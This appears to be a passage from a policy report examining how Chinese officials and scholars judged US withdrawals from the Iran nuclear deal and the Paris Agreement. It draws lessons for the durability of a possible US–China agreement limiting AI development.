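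**The complaint that one president had undone another's deal came mainly from commentators and scholars.** *What America Won't Do after Withdrawing from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018), a commentary on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the *Global Times*, said that although the UN had recognised the deal, "after America elected a new president, the deal was off". Hua Liming, a former Chinese ambassador to Iran, wrote that the exit should have surprised few people, because Trump had overturned nearly everything his predecessor did, and that the deal had never had much public support in the United States (Hua (2018), in *Iran deal pullout brews trouble*). Geng did not mention the change of president, but Chinese spokesmen usually avoid commenting on other countries' elections, so we can infer little from his silence.

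Only the third complaint is directly about whether American promises outlast an election, and Ma connected it to the deal's legal form. He wrote that Obama avoided seeking treaty approval because the Republicans who controlled Congress would have opposed it. This allowed the deal to go ahead but lowered its legal status and left Congress free to reopen the matter every three months. Ma paid more attention to American legal categories than Fu Cong and Gao Fei did in the INF case.

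Even so, Ma did not think the deal's legal form explained the exit. He called the exit a retreat made in order to advance, with Trump breaking the deal to force Iran into a much larger one. Other Chinese specialists agreed that Washington's real concern was Iran's influence in the Middle East. iGCU's *Chinese Perspectives on the Iran Nuclear Issue*, a digest from a Peking University institute, translates a 2019 discussion in which former ambassador Yu Hongyang and scholars Lu Jin and Qin Tian said the United States was using the nuclear issue as an excuse to contain Iran. If they were right, no improvement to the nuclear terms would have kept Trump in the deal.

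The digest also includes a 2011 article by Shen Peng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences about Obama's early attempts to improve relations with Iran. Shen concluded that a president's personal will could not overcome the constraints of the American political system. He wrote this four years before the deal and seven before the US withdrawal, so well before Trump took office, at least some Chinese specialists doubted that a president's Iran policy would last.

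### The American reply

Americans who favored leaving argued that the deal's terms were bad, whether or not Iran complied with them. The limits on enrichment would expire, and the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. Some Americans also thought the inspections were incomplete. These objections came up at a US–China expert meeting held by the EastWest Institute, where one American participant answered that the deal had been meant only to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons.

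Some of the deal's defenders partly agreed with the critics. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called the US exit an error, but he wanted a broader framework that covered the years after 2025, ballistic missiles and the region, according to The Iran Primer. Hua Liming, who condemned the exit, conceded that the deal was "not restrictive enough" because it let Iran keep its nuclear potential.

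However, Washington then asked for much more than fixes to those gaps. On 21 May 2018 Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, set out twelve demands, eight of which, by Ma's count, had nothing to do with nuclear weapons or missiles. For example, Iran was to withdraw its forces from Syria and stop supporting the Houthis in Yemen. In return, Pompeo offered to end all sanctions and restore diplomatic relations.

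The Americans also argued that nobody should have expected the deal to bind the next president. On this view, the United States never gave the kind of promise that its critics accuse it of breaking. Obama had made the deal on his own authority, without a Senate vote, and members of Congress warned at the time that it would last only as long as a president supported it. Ethics & International Affairs' *American Reliability* (2018) describes Obama and Iran's leaders as gambling that later presidents would accept the deal. Congress had also arranged its own vote so that most members could oppose the deal without stopping it.

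This argument is persuasive as a warning to future partners but weaker as a defence of the secondary sanctions. The deal's expiry dates and lack of missile limits may be reasons to leave it, but they do not justify punishing a Chinese company for doing business that the deal had encouraged.

### What the exit cost Chinese firms

On 25 September 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned two tanker units of COSCO, China's state-owned shipping group, for trading in Iranian oil. It acted under the order Trump had used to restore the sanctions lifted under the deal, according to WorldECR's *OFAC removes COSCO Shipping Tanker (Dalian) from SDN list* (2020), so the penalty followed directly from the US exit. COSCO controlled more than 5% of the world's largest crude oil tankers. Oil companies rushed to replace its ships, and on 14 October the price of a voyage from the US Gulf coast to China reached a record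 $21 million, according to S&P Global. One analyst estimated that more than 25 supertankers were out of the market for three months (Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. to lift Iran-related sanctions on units of Chinese shipper COSCO*).

China got part of this penalty reversed by bargaining. The Treasury removed one of the two units from its sanctions list on 31 January 2020, after Beijing complained during trade talks (Maritime Professional, *US Lifts Sanctions on COSCO's Dalian Unit*, 2020). An analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group took this as a sign that Washington would be cautious about targeting major Chinese state companies again soon (S&P Global, 2020).

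The state oil company CNPC lost a larger project. In 2017 it had joined the French company Total and an Iranian firm in a $4.8 billion plan to develop part of South Pars, the world's largest gas field. When Total pulled out in August 2018 for fear of the sanctions, CNPC took over its share, raising its own to 80.1%, according to Iranian officials quoted in DW's *China's CNPC takes over Total's share in Iran gas project*. CNPC suspended its investment that December, and Iran confirmed in October 2019 that the company had left the project, as Offshore Technology reports.

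Ma had predicted this kind of retreat on commercial grounds. China's trade with the United States was worth about $636 billion in 2017, against $37 billion with Iran, and he thought almost no country would break with Washington for Iran's sake. Bank of Kunlun, which specialised in financing trade with Iran, had already told customers in October 2018 that it would stop accepting payments. Lu Jin, by contrast, advised Chinese companies to stay in the Iranian market (Peking University (2020)). Hua Liming had been even more optimistic. He wrote four days after the exit that Trump had not forced China or Russia to follow the United States, but sixteen months later COSCO's tankers were under sanctions.

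However, small private refineries in China, known as teapots, kept buying Iranian oil at a discount, since most of them depended less on the American financial system than the state refiners did. By April 2026 China was taking about 90% of Iran's oil exports, according to a US Treasury alert described in CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions*. That month the Treasury imposed sanctions on a large refinery owned by Hengli, having already penalised four others in 2025.

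Beijing responded much more forcefully than it had in 2019. On 2 May 2026 the commerce ministry forbade anyone to recognise, enforce or comply with the sanctions on the five refineries (Xinhua's *China blocks U.S. sanctions on five Chinese firms* (2026)). This was China's first use of its blocking law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions*. Companies could apply for an exemption if complying with the order would cause them exceptional hardship (Fortune, 2026). Beijing also limited its banks' exposure to the sanctions it was publicly defying. A day before the order, China's financial regulator had told banks to stop making new loans to the same five refineries.

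### Who could still trigger snapback

Iran kept to the deal for a year after the United States left, then began to exceed its limits in stages. Xu Chunyang, a researcher at the China Institute of Nuclear Information and Economics, wrote in 2021 that Iran had begun to "violate the agreement", in iGCU's translation. But Chinese officials prefer to say that American sanctions forced Iran to reduce its compliance.

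In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany prepared to trigger snapback before Resolution 2231 expired that October. Fu Cong, who had given the 2019 missile briefing and was now China's ambassador to the UN, tried to stop them with a formal note (Fu (2025), in *Letter dated 19 August 2025 from the Permanent Representative of China*). He argued that the Security Council's endorsement had made the deal "an inseparable part of the resolution and legally binding". He said the United States had then failed to carry it out, and that it would be unfair to punish Iran without first dealing with the American failure. He also said the Europeans first had to take their complaint through the deal's dispute procedure.

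The three European governments went ahead on 28 August. According to Security Council Report (2025), China and Russia replied in the Council that the Europeans no longer had standing to invoke the resolution, because they had failed to meet their own obligations under the deal and had reimposed national sanctions. Under this principle of reciprocity, a state that does not keep its side of a bargain may not enforce the other side. China was applying it to governments that had never left the deal.

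Fu's argument had weaknesses. He said the Joint Commission had never activated the dispute procedure because the American exit had left it unable to work effectively. If so, nobody could have completed the step he demanded, and the exit would have disabled snapback for every remaining participant. Yet Iran Watch's *China to Continue Committing to Safeguarding and Implementing the JCPOA* (2018) reports that the Commission met without the United States on 25 May 2018, with a Chinese delegation present. And if Resolution 2231 made the deal binding, the snapback clause was binding too.

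Even if Fu was right that the deal had become law, that gave China little help against Washington. The United States could veto any attempt by the Council to enforce the deal against it. Snapback applied only to Iran's failures to comply. If the United States left, the only remedy was for Iran to stop complying too.

China and Russia proposed extending the resolution instead. An early draft would have barred the Council from acting on Iran's nuclear programme during the extension, which would also have prevented snapback. They removed that clause, but Western members still objected that Iran would not have to do anything in return. No alternative passed, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

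The two sides now disagree about whether those sanctions legally exist. In October 2025, China, Russia and Iran declared that the Europeans "lack the requisite standing" and that every provision of Resolution 2231 had ended on 18 October (Fu, Iravani and Nebenzia (2025), in *Letter dated 30 October 2025 from the Permanent Representatives*). Britain maintains that the resolution is still in force and points to more than 60 IAEA reports on Iran's nuclear escalation over six years (United Nations, *Non-proliferation*). In September 2026, China vetoed the renewal of UN monitoring of the sanctions.

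### Force during negotiations

The United States has twice used force against Iran after opening talks with it. In June 2025, after two months of negotiations, Israel attacked Iran, and American aircraft then struck Iranian nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026, three weeks into another round of talks, the United States and Israel began a much larger war and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

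After the first attack, Fu told the Security Council that the United States had struck "at the expense of its own credibility" and had undermined a negotiation it had started, according to Xinhua (2025). He traced the crisis to the US exit from the deal in 2018. This was an explicit official judgement on American reliability, though Fu overstated his case by insisting that Iran was still meeting its non-proliferation obligations. On 12 June, the day before Israel's attack, the IAEA had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement for the first time since 2005. Fu complained that the agency's board had acted without adequate consultation.

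Geng Shuang was by then a Chinese diplomat at the UN. That autumn, a few months before the second attack, he urged Washington to commit "unequivocally to refrain from further military strikes against Iran", China Daily reports.

On 1 March 2026 Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told his Russian counterpart that it was "unacceptable" to attack Iran "in the midst of their ongoing negotiations" (Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Has a Phone Call with Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov* (2026)). Wang, a Politburo member who outranks Fu, also condemned the killing of a foreign leader and the use of force without the Security Council's approval. The next day Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Wang that the United States had now attacked Iran twice during negotiations. The Chinese account of the call includes that remark but does not show Wang addressing it (Chinese Foreign Ministry's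 *Wang Yi Has a Phone Call with Iranian Foreign Minister* (2026)). The American government said that it had gone to war partly to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

China nevertheless kept recommending agreements with Washington. On 24 March Wang urged Araghchi to seize every opportunity for peace talks (Reuters 2026). On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. Two weeks later Wang said the priority was to "safeguard and implement" it and work towards a comprehensive agreement (Xinhua's *China calls for maintaining momentum of negotiations between U.S., Iran* (2026)). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

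In August the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened secondary sanctions on countries that trade with Iran. Chinese spokesman Lin Jian again called for negotiations and said China would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests, according to Xinhua's *China calls for political settlement in response to U.S. secondary sanctions* (2026).

China had little to lose from Wang's advice, since Iran would bear most of the risk if Washington broke its word again. China also badly wanted oil to flow through the strait. Still, even after the US exit from the nuclear deal and two attacks on Iran, China's foreign minister thought Iran was better off with a signed US agreement than without one. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing considers agreements with the United States worthless.

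### Deals that depend on sanctions relief

Sanctions relief is an unusually fragile benefit. A president can restore sanctions with an order, but the relief is worth little unless companies invest, and they have to plan years ahead. Total left the July 2017 South Pars contract after about a year, and CNPC left after little more than two. A company that expects the next president to restore sanctions may never invest, so fear of a US exit can reduce a deal's value even while everyone is keeping it.

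Iran's concessions were partly reversible too. Hua Liming noted in 2018 that Iran could restart about 10,000 idle centrifuges. Ma reported that Iran was taking back enriched uranium it had stored in Russia. Being able to reverse its concessions gave Iran some protection, but the threat to resume enrichment did not bring the United States back into the deal, and it later gave the Europeans grounds for snapback.

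The experience made Iran more hesitant about the next deal. In 2021 Qin Tian of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading state think tank, explained that Iran's new president, Ebrahim Raisi, was in no hurry to restore the agreement because Iran would be left powerless if the United States withdrew again. Raisi therefore preferred to slow the talks and demand more, Qin said.

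The ease of restoring sanctions was also deliberate, because Western governments did not trust Iran and wanted to be able to punish cheating quickly.

An AI agreement could have the same problem if Washington offered to relax its export controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese limits on AI training. A later president could tighten the controls again and press foreign suppliers to restrict their sales too, much as Trump pressed the firms that stayed in Iran. A Chinese negotiator who remembered COSCO and South Pars would have reason to prefer early deliveries of chips to a licence to buy them over many years, because Washington could stop later shipments much more easily than it could take back chips already running in Chinese data centres.

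## The Paris Agreement, left, rejoined and left again

The Paris Agreement grew partly out of a deal between the United States and China. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their climate targets together. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. In a joint statement that China's foreign ministry published on 1 April 2016, the two presidents called their climate work "an enduring legacy of the partnership between our two countries".

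On 1 June 2017, Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The exit took effect the day after the 2020 presidential election, which Joe Biden won, and Biden brought the country back in 107 days later. Trump ordered a second exit when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect in late January 2026.

By then Trump had gone further, signing a memorandum on 7 January 2026 on leaving 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The list includes the 1992 UN climate convention, the treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The administration's stated reason was that the bodies "no longer serve American interests" (White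 House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). The US formally notified the UN on 27 February 2026 that it was leaving the convention, and its membership will end a year later (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026).

An earlier case is the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emission targets for rich countries. Bill Clinton signed it in 1998, but the Senate opposed it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) explains that American opponents objected mainly because the protocol did not require large developing countries such as China and India to cut emissions. The complaint had some force, and it helps explain why the Paris Agreement asks every party for a target. Trump made a similar complaint in 2025, saying that the United States would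 not "sabotage our own industries" while others polluted "with impunity". China is now the world's largest emitter, but under the Paris Agreement each government chooses its own target, so a president who thought Obama's too costly could have stayed in and promised less.

### One exit or a cycle

After a single exit, a partner can hope that the president was an exception or, if the exit looks permanent, plan without the United States. A commitment that changes with the party in power is harder to plan around, because even a sincere return is weak evidence of what the United States will do after the next election.

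If one party always left, the other always rejoined, and each won half of all presidential elections, the United States would be a member about half the time. Its chance of staying in through three elections in a row would be only one in eight. Half-time membership still has some value if the benefits add up year by year, as emission cuts do, but very little if the agreement depends on unbroken restraint.

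Climate targets also fall due long after the president who set them has left office. Obama's 2025 target came due three presidencies later. In 2021 Biden promised to halve US emissions from 2005 levels by 2030, two presidential terms after the one he was serving.

The record fits this cycle imperfectly. Trump ordered both exits from the Paris Agreement, so they could reflect his own views more than his party's. George W. Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol supports the party explanation, since he was a conventional Republican, but the Senate had already opposed the protocol while Clinton was president.

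Some commentators in Chinese state media describe a cycle of US exits and returns. In a CGTN opinion piece, *A second US withdrawal from Paris Climate Agreement*, Ranaraja (2026) took the repeated exits as a sign of "the deep political divide in the United States over climate change". Writing on the website Huanqiu, Wei Han of Beijing Foreign Studies University traced US policy through Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again, and concluded that the second exit had weakened the basis of trust for climate cooperation. The China Daily editorial *Climate pact withdrawal breaks trust in US* (2025) went beyond climate targets and argued that the exit "necessarily calls into question a host of other US commitments", though its example was climate aid to poorer countries.

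Chinese officials were already wary when the United States rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021. Han Zheng, then a vice-premier, welcomed the return but said that China expected Washington "to uphold the agreement". The foreign ministry's Hua Chunying called it "a truant getting back to class", the South China Morning Post reported. On 16 April, while Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, was in Shanghai for talks, Hua's colleague Zhao Lijian blamed the United States for delaying progress towards the Paris goals, according to Bloomberg's *China Criticizes U.S. on Climate as Xi Meets Merkel, Macron* (2021).

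China cooperated anyway. After those talks, Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, issued the *China-U.S. Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (2021), which committed both countries to work with each other and through the Paris Agreement. That November, in another joint declaration with Washington, China promised for the first time to cut its methane emissions. But Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that this declaration contained no ceiling on China's emissions and no timetable for reducing them. China may have held back because it doubted that the Americans would stay in the agreement, or just as plausibly because it dislikes outside limits on its economy. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

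### What China said in 2017

China's official response to the first US withdrawal was mild. Michael Swaine's August 2017 survey of the Chinese reaction, *Chinese Attitudes toward the U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Climate Accords*, separated authoritative statements from the rest and found that officials uniformly avoided criticising Trump's decision directly. They repeated that "no country can stand aloof" from climate change and promised that China would carry out the agreement however other countries might change. At most, one statement implied that Washington was being irresponsible. Xi had come closest to a warning in Geneva that January, before the decision, when he said that "we must ensure this endeavor is not derailed".

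Scholars and newspapers were blunter, though Swaine found more disappointment than anger. Before the US withdrew, one Chinese scholar said an American reversal would be "catastrophic". Afterwards, a *Global Times* editorial argued that Trump cared only about what affected his domestic supporters, so China should not expect to persuade him.

Specialists disagreed about the practical damage. Qi Ye of Tsinghua University expected no change in Chinese policy, because cutting emissions also served China's own environmental goals. Liu Qiang, an energy economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thought a US exit would be mostly symbolic but warned that it would reduce China's motivation to build a carbon market. Chai Qimin, of a government climate centre, said the negative American attitude had already hurt many Chinese clean-energy companies' valuations and ability to borrow.

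None of Swaine's Chinese sources claimed that the exit would benefit China, and several denied that China could replace the United States as a global leader. Many Western commentators, by contrast, expected Beijing to be pleased. Pennington (2017), in *Trump's exit from Paris agreement could open door for China to lead*, suggested that the exit could speed China's rise to leadership on climate and on very different issues.

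Swaine expected this caution to last as long as Xi was cultivating good relations with Trump. He also thought Beijing hoped Trump or a successor would reverse course. That hope would have made little sense if Chinese leaders had already stopped believing American promises on climate. By August 2019, relations were much worse and Fu Cong was listing the Paris exit among America's abandoned obligations, although the exit itself had not changed in those two years.

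### Shaken but not broken

Zhang Haibin, a professor of international relations at Peking University, and colleagues published the most careful Chinese study of the first US withdrawal about eighteen months after Trump announced it (*China International Strategy Review*, 2018). They examined how the announcement had affected the rules and structure of the climate regime.

They assessed the rules by looking at the regime's goals, the principle that rich and poor countries have different duties, the system of self-chosen targets, the scientific work and the political support. The goals had survived, and governments had reaffirmed them at UN conferences in 2017 and 2018. The IPCC had published its report on 1.5°C of warming on time, although the US government was cutting research funding. Political support was broadly stable, and China, India, Brazil and South Africa were more united than before.

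The self-chosen targets were the part most open to a chain reaction, because if one large country could drop its promise without consequences, others might do the same. But in December 2018 the parties adopted detailed rules for carrying out the agreement. Zhang and colleagues explained that the danger to the agreement had made most countries feel more need for unity, which improved the mood of the talks.

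They found damage to the principle that countries have different duties, which matters a great deal to China. As the United States left, some rich countries pressed China to cut more, report more and give more aid, and even questioned whether it was still a developing country. A US exit can therefore harm China even when the agreement survives, because other countries turn to China to fill the gap.

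The US withdrawal changed the structure of climate cooperation more than its rules. Under Obama, the United States and China had led the talks as a "G2", and Zhang and colleagues credited the two presidents' joint statements with removing key obstacles to the Paris conference. With that partnership gone, they saw a possible replacement in a "C5" of China, the EU, India, South Africa and Canada. Cities and private groups were also doing more. US money was harder to replace. Obama had pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, and Trump cancelled the $2 billion still unpaid.

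The study also reports a modelling result relevant to other kinds of agreement. If countries divide a fixed amount of remaining carbon emissions among themselves, and the United States then leaves and emits more than its share, the EU, China and Japan have less left to emit and must make more expensive cuts. The Paris Agreement does not assign such shares, so no party's legal duties grew when the United States left, but the cost of reaching the common temperature goal still rose for everyone else.

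Zhang and colleagues concluded that the exit had not fundamentally damaged the regime's principles and that the world was "gradually adapting" to climate governance without leadership from the US federal government. They called these conclusions preliminary, with good reason. Their evidence that the mood had improved was an interview with Xie Zhenhua, who represented China in the talks and had an interest in saying they were going well. More importantly, the United States was still legally a party in 2018, so the study measured reactions to an announced exit that other governments could still hope the next president would cancel.

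The second exit is a better test, and so far it supports them. No other country has followed the United States out, according to *Resources*, the magazine of Resources for the Future. The United States is now outside the agreement alongside Iran, Libya and Yemen. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme reported that, among countries whose emissions rose in 2025, the United States accounted for about 70% of the increase. Every other top-20 economy had cut its emissions or slowed their growth, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). The UN report's lead author estimated that the US policy change would add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100.

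The UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, that November ran longer than any before it and ended without its main political text, the "Antalya pact". The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the draft because it did not deal clearly with fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung blamed the failure on the EU's insistence on that point in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), published by a group sympathetic to developing countries. Delegates still adopted many smaller decisions.

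The absence of the United States may have contributed to the failure. Sue Biniaz, a former US negotiator and one of the agreement's main legal architects, told Carbon Brief in January that the United States often acted as a broker and that talks might be harder without it. But Europe and the developing countries were arguing about fossil fuels and money long before Trump took office. Li Gao, who led the Chinese delegation, said he was deeply disappointed but urged countries not to lose confidence in the process or blame one another, according to the Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026).

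Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that before the conference, Li had called unilateralism a "new challenge" for climate cooperation. The word sometimes refers to policies of governments other than the US. In Antalya, the negotiating group that includes China used it to describe carbon border taxes, which the EU imposes on imports.

### January 2026

When Trump ordered the second Paris exit in January 2025, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said only that China was "concerned" and that its own resolve would not change, according to a ministry transcript. A year later, after the memorandum on the 66 bodies, his colleague Mao Ning was sharper. In the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on January 8, 2026*, she began, "It's not the first time for the U.S. to withdraw from such entities," and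 added that international organisations do not exist to serve "the selfish interest of any particular country". State television translated her opening more wearily as "It is no longer news" (CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/US/International Organizations* (2026)). Mao used the exits to praise the UN and to present China as its supporter, but she did not say that they made American promises to China less believable.

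Zhu Jiejin, who studies international organisations at Fudan University in Shanghai, told China Daily that leadership rests on credibility and that Trump was damaging America's (Yang and Mo, 2026, *Exit of US from key intl groups draws criticism*). He summed up Trump's approach as "use it if it fits, quit if it doesn't", an explanation common among Chinese scholars. The newspaper also interviewed Yuan Sha of the China Institute of International Studies, a foreign ministry think tank, who was more worried about money because the United States pays about a fifth of the UN's regular budget.

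Zhu also said that Trump generally followed withdrawal procedures in his first term, but that the United States now simply stops taking part and paying, even where a treaty requires it to continue. This is partly right. The United States skipped the 2025 climate summit, stopped funding the climate convention and failed to report its emissions that year, in breach of a treaty it had not yet left. In the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026), the secretary-general also reminded Washington that its assessed share of the UN's regular budget is a legal obligation. However, the administration told agencies in the memorandum to stop funding UN bodies only "to the extent permitted by law", and seven weeks later it gave the formal notice that the climate convention requires.

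At least one Chinese researcher appears to have expected the United States to return to the agreement. Liu (2026), who studies the United States at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in *Braced for impact* that the "temporary absence of a single country" might slow climate governance but could not change its course.

Rejoining could be harder next time. A country must belong to the climate convention to join the Paris Agreement, and the US exit from the convention will be complete almost two years before the next president takes office. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1992. Biniaz and Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, think a future president could rely on that vote to rejoin without a new one. The United States would then be back in the convention 90 days after filing its papers. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge expert on the climate talks, thinks rejoining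 would require a new two-thirds vote and that there is therefore "no way back now". No court has ruled on the question. If Depledge is right, a president would need the Senate to undo an exit that a predecessor made alone.

### An agreement that can run without the United States

The Paris Agreement has survived two US exits largely because of how its negotiators designed it. Each party sets its own target, so China's did not lapse or change when the American one disappeared. Decisions need broad consent among the parties, and no single member runs the system. The central office is also cheap enough for others to fund. The United States normally paid about 22% of its core budget, and the billionaire Michael Bloomberg and other donors promised to cover the gap.

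Self-interest also keeps countries in the agreement. By Liu's figures, China makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and 70% of its wind power equipment, so it profits when other countries move to clean energy, whether or not the United States does.

The parts that relied on American money have done worse. Trump's second administration cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund and gave up the US seat on its board. The United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions to the IPCC since its founding, but gave nothing in 2025. Negotiators who fear a US exit would do well to spread any joint institution's funding widely from the start.

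This kind of durability has drawbacks. No party's target depends on anyone else's, so the others had nothing to withhold when the United States left. The agreement also requires so little that staying in is easy. Even if every country kept its current promises, the world would warm by about 2.6°C by 2100, far above the agreed limit.

Parts of an AI agreement could work the same way. Countries could report serious accidents, share methods for testing AI systems or fund a scientific panel, and the remaining countries would still benefit if the United States left.

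A limit on developing the most powerful AI systems would not survive a US withdrawal as well as the Paris Agreement has. A tonne of carbon dioxide that China avoids reduces warming whatever the United States emits. But if the danger comes from the most advanced system anyone builds, restraint in China does little to reduce it while American companies, which lead the field, keep building more advanced systems. China would also fall further behind its main rival if it alone stopped training advanced AI, whereas it gets electricity and exports from building solar plants even if the United States builds none.

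Such a limit on AI development would be closer to the fixed carbon budget in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where one country's exit raises the cost for everyone who stays. Beijing would therefore have good reason to want the limit to lapse if the United States left, even though China has kept its climate target through both American exits.

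## How Chinese scholars explain the withdrawals, and how well the explanations hold

Chinese officials mostly condemn the US withdrawals, while Chinese scholars have tried to explain them. Negotiators need to know the cause, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. The scholars repeatedly offer four explanations: treaty law that barely restrains any state, a selective US calculation of costs and influence, American domestic politics, and poor leadership. Several of these scholars end by praising Chinese diplomacy, which adds little to their arguments.

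### Lawful but not legitimate

*The Treaty Withdrawal Mechanism* (2020), by Jiang He, a law professor at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law in Wuhan, gives the fullest legal account. Jiang bases his analysis on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a party leave a treaty by using its withdrawal clause. When a treaty has no such clause, Article 56 forbids leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The drafters added the exception for a treaty's "nature" at the last moment, by 26 votes to 25 with 37 abstentions. Jiang concludes that international law puts almost no substantive limit on withdrawal.

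A clause in the INF Treaty let a party leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Jiang reasons that the American exit was lawful because each state decides for itself what its supreme interests are and whether something threatens them.

But Jiang also asks whether an exit is legitimate, that is, whether it respects the basic values of international law, above all peace and security. Jiang considers the INF exit illegitimate because it revived the danger of an arms race and could tempt more countries to build nuclear weapons. Jiang reaches the same judgment about France's 2013 exit from the UN's industrial development organisation. France followed the rules and paid what it owed, but its exit weakened a body that helps poorer countries.

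Jiang does not discuss the American charge that Russia was cheating. A treaty that one side secretly breaks may no longer do much for peace, so the withdrawal can't be condemned under the test of legitimacy until that charge is answered.

Jiang also cites two counts of treaty exits. States withdrew from multilateral treaties 710 times between 1970 and 1994, twice as often as in the previous 25 years. From 1995 to 2019 there were 624 withdrawals and terminations, a smaller share of treaty ratifications than before. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different sources, and both cover all countries, including North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The figures are in tension with Jiang's later remark that exits driven by neoliberalism are growing by the day.

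If Jiang is right about the law, an AI treaty with a "supreme interests" clause would let Washington leave whenever it chose, and Beijing would have no legal grounds to object. Jiang calls for better exit rules only in general terms and puts more hope in soft law, meaning non-binding texts that still shape behaviour. The model is the memoranda and plans that China has signed with other governments under its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Jiang thinks partner countries observe these texts in practice, and that some may become treaties or customary law.

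Soft law is a strange remedy for withdrawal, since the Iran deal was itself a political commitment and Trump left it without notice. Soft law works best when each side already wants to do what the text says, as a country usually does when it has asked for a railway. It would be much less effective at holding a government to a limit on AI training that it regretted signing.

### Cheap bodies and costly ones

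In a January opinion piece for Huanqiu, Xie Yi of Beijing Forestry University and Jia Weilie, a researcher at a sustainability centre in Budapest, point out that the United States stayed in CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, and in older treaties on wetlands and the ozone layer (Xie and Jia 2026). They were writing after Trump had ordered the exit from 66 bodies and the United States had formally left the World Health Organization with about $260 million unpaid.

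Xie and Jia explain the pattern by cost and control. The climate convention and the WHO require long-term funding and changes that affect sensitive domestic interests. CITES costs the American economy little, and the United States can use the treaty's lists of protected species and compliance reviews to influence other countries' trade. Xie and Jia conclude that Washington objects to agreements that are expensive and that it cannot lead. They expect it to keep control of specialised treaties, disrupt bodies where developing countries might organise against it, and leave those it no longer controls.

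On this account, the terms of an AI agreement would matter far more than its legal form. American companies lead the field, so the United States could expect to shape shared methods for testing AI systems and would probably stay in an agreement on them. A cap on training the most powerful systems would cost those companies a great deal, and the United States would probably leave once the losses began.

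The case of the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, fits this explanation well. According to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), Trump threatened in 2018 to leave the union, then negotiated lower costs for the United States, particularly in comparison with China. Because it had won better terms, the United States dropped the threat before the waiting period ended and remained a member.

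Xie and Jia's explanation fits other cases less well. The list of 66 includes the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the International Tropical Timber Organization, small technical bodies of the kind they expect Washington to stay in. Trump also left the Paris Agreement, although he could have lowered the American target instead, and Biden then rejoined it under much the same rules. Xie and Jia do not explain why the two presidents disagreed about whether the agreement was worth its cost.

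### One president or two parties

Zhao Minghao and Qiu Jiachang of Fudan University in Shanghai attribute the withdrawals to Trump himself. *Navigating a Competitive Multipolar World* (Zhao and Qiu 2025) describes a foreign policy that extends his domestic programme. In their account, Trump makes the decisions personally and hands them down, prefers big deals, and uses unpredictability to put pressure on others. They call his withdrawals "exit diplomacy" and trace them to his belief that the United States puts more into the international order than it gets back.

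A partner who accepts this account should worry less about the text of an agreement than about whether Trump still likes it. Zhao and Qiu report that Trump is often the least hawkish voice in his administration's discussions of China, so if China waits for his successor, it might face a president who keeps promises better but offers less. They think a grand bargain is unlikely in Trump's second term, but that the two countries could reach agreements in stages, or frameworks to fill in later.

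Trump could leave such an agreement more easily if the domestic checks on him were weak. Zhang Yuyan, a senior economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, assessed those checks in *Trump's Return and New Trends in Great-Power Relations* (2025), a symposium of Chinese specialists. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, so Zhang expected little resistance there before the 2026 midterm elections. Loyalty tests had weakened the civil service, and opinion polls then favoured Trump. The Supreme Court was harder to predict. Republican presidents had nominated six of its nine justices, but it had ruled 5–4 against Trump's freeze on foreign aid payments.

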